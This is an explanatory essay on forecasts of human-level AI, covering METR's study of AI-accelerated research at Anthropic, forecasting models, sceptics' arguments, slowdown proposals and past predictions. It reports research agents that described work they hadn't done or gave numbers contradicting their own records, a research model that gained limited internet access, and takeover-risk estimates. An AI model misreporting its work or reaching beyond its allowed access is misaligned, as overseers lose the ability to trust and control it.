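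Anthropic had reasons both to play up the acceleration and to play it down. Investors like fast progress, and the company was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just urged the industry to slow down. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, where the central estimate was just under two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In this case, at least, Anthropic's public wording made the speedup sound smaller than its private figures did.

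The factor of two matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company has already met it.

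### How much faster researchers have become

Cotra's guess of a tenfold labor speedup has one piece of direct support. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. By October 2026, the reported speedup had reached 12-fold. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers impossible to believe. In an earlier article, he had used a labor speedup of seven to explain METR's result. He then calculated that, in Greenblatt's model, this speedup would make software progress 2.9 times as fast, and that Anthropic would have to lose 91% of its experimental computing power to cancel the gain. With such a speedup, Anthropic would also rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, though he suspects that few of those researchers would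 agree.

OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to a labor speedup of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. This figure is not quite comparable with those from the Anthropic polls, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant. The 1.3 measures only what newer models add to it, so the gain over having no AI must be larger. Tadepalli accepts that the true speedup is probably higher than 1.3, but not by much.

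Other evidence mostly falls between these extremes. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since AI writes much of the code and nobody knows whether each line is worth as much as before. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though not all of his colleagues agree.

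Surveys give lower figures, and even these may be too high. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. When METR asked about speed instead of value, the median answer was a factor of 3. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence of low risk, and judged it weak because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

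METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured speedup by experiment instead of asking people to judge their own. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours of working time to make a program for training models run faster, and randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. If three model generations in a row each brought the same speedup to everything a researcher does, the combined speedup would be nearly six times. But this was a pilot with a single task, and AI does best on tasks with a clear score, as this one had, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding which experiments are worth running.

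So a threefold speedup seems believable, while a tenfold one has little support apart from the polls. In the table above, a threefold speedup makes overall progress 1.55 times as fast, which is within METR's range but accounts for only part of the doubling.

### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli's candidate explanation is faster growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers are working faster has good reason to let them run more experiments, and he thinks it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to have done so.

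In Greenblatt's model, doubling this computing power relative to its usual trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, AI would then have to speed up labor by a factor of about 3, instead of 5.3, to double overall progress. In his November 28 article, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, without figures. It's also debatable whether that extra power should reduce the credit AI gets for the acceleration. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still the reason for the acceleration. For a forecast, though, it matters a lot which input grew. A company can give every researcher a better model without building anything new, but it can't keep doubling its experiments without running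 short of chips and power, or taking chips away from training and paying customers. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is real but will be harder to sustain.

He also points to Google DeepMind. By autumn 2026 its Gemini 4 models had caught up with the best public models on many tests, even though its published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If help from AI decided who was ahead, Google should have been falling behind. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as Tadepalli partly admits, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have much better models that they haven't released.

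Davidson thinks the study counts against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the moderate view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power limits the speedup only once progress is several times faster than today. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but says it "could still go either way".

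### The AI Futures Model in 2026

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate when this loop will happen. Its model simulates a leading company whose AI takes over coding and then gradually acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. The more of the work AI does, the faster effective compute grows. The simulation requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, which the forecasters originally derived from METR's time horizons.

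In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Horizons had been growing faster than either expected, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the target to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his 18-month shift came from his revised target rather than the measurements.

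The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the dates only slightly but added two methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the *extra* speed, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. If D is the doubling time in months, the wait is

D × log₂((speedup needed − 1) ÷ (speedup today − 1))

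Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder. Those estimates imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes only his estimate of today's speedup.

| Speedup in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of an early-2026 METR study, which METR thinks is biased downward | April 2030 |
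| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in Anthropic's April staff survey | September 2027 |

Disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore shifts the forecast by about two and a half years. The medians of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's full forecasts, which combine all three methods with their own judgment, differed by almost as much. Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 and a 90th percentile of April 2030. Lifland gave a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070.

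METR's study then surprised all of them. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a SAR in 2027, though they reached their dates in several ways. They put the chance of TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at 35% to 65% before 2028. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason.

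| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup that each point of the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
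| Exponential growth in the labor speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because nearly all the methods start from METR's study, Anthropic's data about itself or its employees' opinions. An error in one of these would move several dates at once. The full model's date, the earliest, is also questionable because it depends on requiring the model to match a 1.7-fold speedup. That requirement discards at least 96% of the simulations and keeps those in which AI research is unusually easy to automate. When the group also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast became later, because that implies slower growth than in the fastest simulations.

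When a measurement contradicts a model this badly, either may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a speedup this large in 10% of cases where the true speedup was smaller (an invented rate), and in every case where it really was this large. Starting from the model's 4%, the chance that the speedup is really that large rises only to 29%. Someone who trusts METR more, or who never trusted the model, would get a much higher number. The group mostly thinks its model is at fault, and it is well placed to judge because it built the model. But Tadepalli's objections give some reason to keep some probability on the older, later dates.

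All these forecasts assume no large deliberate slowdown in AI development, though the forecasters are calling for one. To take invented figures, if someone gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without such a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, the overall chance of it arriving in 2027 is 45%.

### From AI research to every other kind of expertise

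A SAR wouldn't cure diseases by itself, so the step from a SAR to TED-AI matters more for medicine. Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's study contains no evidence about this step. The AI Futures Model assumes that better AI research will lead to TED-AI. People with longer timelines usually doubt this because they think AI will need data from other fields, which it can't produce by improving its own code. A SAR can test a training idea in hours or days, but it might need results from years-long trials to learn which drug candidates fail in patients. People who hold this view have no reason to change their minds just because Anthropic is improving its models faster.

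Paul Christiano doesn't expect it to stall for long. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, now heads the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI companies could within a year have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his lower figure for AI actually taking control. The one in three figure is the better guide to timelines because it concerns what AI could do. An AI able to overthrow a government would probably have to exceed the standard for TED-AI, so his forecast is about as aggressive as the AI Futures Project's.

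Others who take the same evidence seriously expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a SAR in 2027, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In a late November debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. A medical funder who believes Erdil would expect many projects that finish in the early 2030s to be useful, while one who believes Kokotajlo would worry about nearly every project that takes longer than a year.

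### Dates from the heads of the companies

The heads of the three leading companies have also given dates, each for a different kind of AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away, though it might take considerably longer. He means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is close to TED-AI. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely. That is a company target for something like a SAR, so it shouldn't count as a median forecast. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

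These statements all came before METR's study, and the men who made them may have changed their dates since. They see results that outsiders don't, but they also need investors to pay for data centers that are worth building only if AI soon becomes far more valuable. That gives them a motive to name early dates, so it would be reasonable to push their dates back somewhat. This motive doesn't explain why the dates differ, since Hassabis also runs a laboratory that spends heavily on AI, yet he named a later date than Amodei. Hassabis's date was for a standard that leaves less room for AI to be brilliant at science and poor at something else.

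## Reasons to expect many decades or longer

Yann LeCun thinks the companies whose heads gave those dates are building the wrong kind of system. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and left Meta to start the company AMI Labs. At a conference in July, he explained why he considers large language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

Other people expect a long wait because they doubt that AI will do well on work a computer can't check, or because they expect robots to lag behind software. Some think hospitals, courts and companies will change too slowly for AI to matter soon, and some hope governments will stop anyone from building it. Most of these obstacles could delay human-level AI, or the date when people notice its effects, by years or decades, but very few could delay either by centuries.

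### What language models may lack

LeCun's case starts with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

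16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

by sight alone. LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The arithmetic is right, but not all bytes are equally useful. Most of what a child sees at any moment repeats what they saw a moment earlier. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still grow up to reason, hold jobs and do science, so the amount of it can't be what makes people intelligent. The leading models also now train on more than text.

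According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), Yann LeCun pointed out in Seoul in October that no robot can do a new task without training and that no company has built a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, after some 16 years of watching how objects move. LeCun wants to give machines something similar, a "world model" that learns physical cause and effect and predicts what its own actions will do. He accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics, which he attributes to the predictable sequences in both.

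Some claims of this kind soon looked wrong. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make AI agents work, but two months later he called them a powerful alien tool. Wiblin recalls critics saying that agents would first need several breakthroughs, including world models and continual learning (learning from experience on the job). Agents then became good enough to take on whole software projects, though as far as he can tell nobody had made progress on any of those breakthroughs. Instead, more training had made each step less likely to go wrong.

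Now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, it is also hard to defend the claim that language models can only remix what they have read. A narrower version is still defensible. Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, as opposed to answering questions people have already posed.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told an audience in Dubai in December that AGI would not arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. A recent paper from Google researchers, *Humanity's First Exam*, offers some support for his point about reliability. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from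 them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer every version of a question correctly every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models think for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

But all five models could solve everything in the test given four tries, which suggests that they have the ability but use it unreliably. More training fixed this kind of fault in coding agents. Other failures look more like a missing ability. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and a question about whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, so they are bearing it. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered on all three tries that the chains hang slack. Elorian chose its examples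 to show models failing, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. But even uncommon mistakes matter in jobs like nursing, where a nurse has to notice that a patient looks grey.

LeCun's claims about driving and robots therefore still stand, as does the objection about perception. The objection about learning on the job is harder to judge, because one of its strongest proponents now expects superintelligence by 2030 anyway.

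### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

People get better at a job by doing it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that language models don't learn this way, and he cited AI companies' spending as evidence. The companies were paying suppliers to build practice exercises for the models, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If language models were close to learning like people, he reasoned, they could pick up such skills at work and the exercises would be a waste of money.

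In early 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

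In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit his videos. He still doesn't think models can learn on the job, but he now thinks AI will do the research that fixes these weaknesses.

Patel's evidence comes from mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 by persisting and connecting ideas from distant fields. Mathematicians value understanding, so grinding through conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method produces a better model, and they can find out by trying it. Patel therefore thinks grinding will work even better in AI research. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented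 the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, since many researchers already knew about its central mechanism.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that choosing a measure that a system can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, which comes close to measuring learning on the job. He also said that most of the improvement in training data has come from better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

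This only partly answers Wu's objection. A good measure shows whether an idea works, but Patel's argument requires AI to come up with the idea too. His forecast also assumes that automated research will make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. That much progress has already happened once, over about six years, and he says models still cannot learn a job the way people do. The same amount again might not be enough to give them that ability.

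### Work that no computer can check

Several groups have now tested whether agents can come up with research ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and web access. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the papers' authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they made up or picked by hand, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of these flaws during the work, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The papers' original authors scored the agents' write-ups 2 and 1 out of 6.

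Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but both models are now out of date.

Later experiments point the same way. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own papers and listed conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described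 work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A drug research laboratory using such agents would have to check all their work.

Agents have similar trouble in business. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge. Mona hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and dealt with Swedish officials. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. (Most new cafés run by people fail too.)

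Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable work and on open-ended work. The gap is real, but it is much less clear that it is growing. Wiblin thinks nobody can tell, because no common scale covers both kinds of work, and agents are clearly improving at open-ended work. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending machine, the best models went from finishing with about $1,000 to about $10,000 over a year of AI progress. The test's designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would take the models past that figure, but the best strategy in the simulation is odd, so the results may not be good evidence of how well AI would run a real shop.

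The length of the delay depends mostly on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may be all the companies need if it also improves models' judgment. Otherwise, they could end up with models that program superbly but can't run a research project. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects something closer to the second outcome. He thinks AI could automate much of the research on training data and model design within two or three years, and that models will become superhuman at the engineering, but that this "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". Tadepalli also finds it plausible that open-ended work will slow the move from AI research to other fields.

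Neither of them estimates how long the delay would be. Wiblin describes the longest timelines within the AI industry as 15 to 25 years, which means superintelligence between about 2041 and 2051. An Alzheimer's treatment due in 2040 would arrive before then, while a programme planned for the 2060s would come after superintelligence.

### Robots

Robotics matters only for some milestones. TED-AI needs no body, but HLMI must also do physical tasks, such as inserting a cannula into a vein. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots trained on videos of people won't learn to use their hands well, because videos don't record touch. The internet already held vast amounts of text and pictures when language models needed them, but nobody has a comparable store of touch data.

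Recent forecasts for robots are scarce. Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed, according to Patel. If both of his dates are right, full automation will come about 13 years after robots can do these simple tasks. That is a long gap, but 2040 is still much earlier than 2116, the date from the researchers' survey.

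Building the robots would also take time. Suppose, for illustration, that factories made a million capable robots in the first year and doubled their output every year after that. They would have made about a billion after ten years. This would delay the robots' arrival in hospitals but not the survey's milestones, which require only that such machines be feasible, not common. An AI without a body can also employ people, as Mona did with its baristas. A research AI could tell laboratory technicians what to do next, so a shortage of robots might slow its experiments without stopping them.

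### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, people adopt new technology decades after it is invented. They made the general point again in November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, calling AI transformative but saying they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects.

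Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. People who expect superintelligence often say it will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials cause the delay, but complain that both sides stop thinking at that point. They would rather ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing, and how regulators might work differently.

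This is a strong argument about when patients will benefit, but it gives little evidence about when human-level AI will exist. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Someone can accept all their claims about hospitals and still expect TED-AI in 2028.

Slow institutions could hold back AI itself in one way, by making it wait for the trial results it may need to become an expert on drugs. This would delay human-level AI under any definition that requires expertise in every field, and the delay would last for as many rounds of trials as the AI needed. If each round took five years (again an invented figure), four rounds would take 20 years.

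### A deliberate slowdown

People could also decide to wait. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Together the two pauses lasted less than a month, and OpenAI's competitors kept working.

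Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since made a broader proposal, that the leading companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), so the delay would last as long as the safeguards took. Patel reports that Paul Christiano wants companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because a country that stole them could carry on after everyone else had stopped.

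Support for slowing down has grown inside the industry. Wiblin notes that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing how fast AI advances. In 2023 he declined to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause, but he now thinks the benefits of slowing will soon outweigh the drawbacks. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could automate its own research in 2027, says the date will be later if companies or governments act together. Although there have been calls for an international halt, few governments are ready to join one, and a halt that left out either the United States or China would mostly change who reached human-level AI first.

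A halt would also get harder to enforce over time. If computation kept getting 30% cheaper every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $23,000 in 30 years, which a small business could afford. Better algorithms would lower the price further. A ban meant to last for generations would therefore have to cover chips and research as well as large training runs, and every later government would have to keep it in force. Treaties sometimes last that long. But most people now asking for a slowdown want years in which to make AI safe, so their success would delay human-level AI by years rather than generations.

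### What a delay of centuries would require

Only a few of these arguments could put human-level AI in the 2200s. Slow institutions wouldn't, because they mostly delay its use rather than its arrival. Trouble with open-ended work or with robots would have to last through generations of research, which in practice would happen only if solving it required an idea that nobody could find.

Researchers would also have to keep missing such an idea even with AI to help them. The table shows how long a search that would take a given number of years without AI would take if AI made it 1.5, 3 or 10 times as fast.

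| Years needed without AI's help | 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 17 | 5 |
| 200 | 133 | 67 | 20 |
| 600 | 400 | 200 | 60 |

If AI makes research three times faster, a two-century wait for human-level AI would require a missing idea that would take 600 years to find without the speedup, and the field is 70 years old. But this assumes that AI speeds up the search for ideas, and the experiments with research agents suggest that so far it helps far more with engineering. If AI never gets better at finding ideas, one that is 200 years away could stay nearly 200 years away. However, every human brain already contains whatever is missing, and scientists can study brains.

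People who think human-level AI requires a missing idea don't usually expect to wait many decades for it. LeCun founded a company to build world models, which suggests he doesn't think they are a century off. Marcus's recent statements are about the next few years. He says AGI won't come in 2027 and, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), that people needn't fear extinction by 2030. Both claims are compatible with human-level AI arriving in 2035.

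A few people have named much later dates. Brooks put an even chance of AGI at 2200 in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews published before GPT-3. Robin Hanson more recently gave 2150. His reasoning assumes only that progress won't speed up much, not that any particular idea is missing. The measured trends since 2024 are strong evidence against that assumption, at least for work a computer can check.

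These dates are unusual, but some experts take the possibility of such a long wait seriously. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 20% chance that by 2100 most panelists still won't agree that AGI exists.

A lasting ban or a collapse of civilization, for instance after a nuclear war, could also delay human-level AI for centuries. The machines that print advanced chips are among the most complex ever built, and a badly damaged world might be unable to make them for a very long time. The cause of the delay would matter to patients as much as its length. Laboratories could keep looking for cures under a ban or during a long search for a missing idea, with help from AI about as good as today's. After a collapse, most laboratories would probably have closed.

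## How past predictions turned out

People have been predicting when machines will think since at least 1950, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The most famous early predictions were decades too soon. Since 2022, most forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Turing, Simon and 67 computer scientists

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of "making the right identification after five minutes of questioning". No program managed this by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and with another person. The judges took the model for the person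 73% of the time, so Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. It was also a modest prediction, since GPT-4.5 fulfilled it without being able to do most people's jobs.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do. That is close to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), except that Simon didn't require the machines to be cheaper than people. Forty-one years after his 1985 deadline, no machine can do what he described.

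Other researchers of the time were more cautious than Simon, who expected machines to take over all work by 1985. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence group in Edinburgh, published the results in 1973. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so perhaps two-thirds expected to wait 50 years or longer. The 20-year estimate had proved wrong by 1992 and the 50-year estimate by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so only those who chose more than 50 years can still be right.

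### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

The best-known study of past AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. He counted each survey as one prediction, using the median response, so a poll of 67 scientists had the same weight as one journalist's guess.

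Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, often by fifty years, but they also clustered 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The dates in the 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which didn't support a joke they were testing, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

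Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI experts had no special skill at predicting when AI would arrive. This didn't surprise them, because people become good at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts that AI will arrive in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. The comparison had instead used a column showing how each person reached a date, and treated the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority" as the expert ones. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date was therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted an AI researcher could count as an expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.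 Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. AGI researchers here are people working on human-level AI rather than AI in general.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
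| All | 36% | 22% |

Who makes the prediction does matter, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. People who had chosen to work on human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. This could be because they knew more, or because people who expect human-level AI in that period are more likely to choose such jobs. The same two explanations could apply to Anthropic's staff today.

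The cluster itself survived, and it suggests that forecasters weren't responding to evidence, since people said "about 20 years" in every decade. AI Impacts draws a weak version of this conclusion from how similar older and newer predictions look. But a careful forecaster can also keep giving the same wait, because someone who thinks a breakthrough has a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give a median of 20 years. However, someone who had believed this since 1950 would have put the chance of no breakthrough by 2012 at only 12% at the start, and by 2012 should have begun to doubt the 3.4%.

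The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. A 1970 prediction that AI was 75 years away could not have been proved wrong by 2012, because it was for 2045. Predictions that have already failed are therefore bound to be mostly short ones, so finding many that gave about 20 years doesn't show that people who say 20 years today will be wrong too.

### What forecasters expected just before ChatGPT

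Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) are much easier to score. For four months in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated probabilities, debated them in teams and revised them. The tournament ended on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the participants' median answers about AGI.

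| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the first "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom affirms AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

Bostrom is a philosopher who has written about superintelligence, and the institute used his opinion to settle the question because there was no agreed test. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Only nine AI experts gave a year for advanced AI, and only five answered the questions about Bostrom.

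The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. Soon after the tournament, the institute asked 78 of them directly for the chance of AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor or something equally transformative. Their median was 13%, lower than the chance they had given that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Their answers depended heavily on the question, as did the AI researchers' forecasts of 2047 and 2116.

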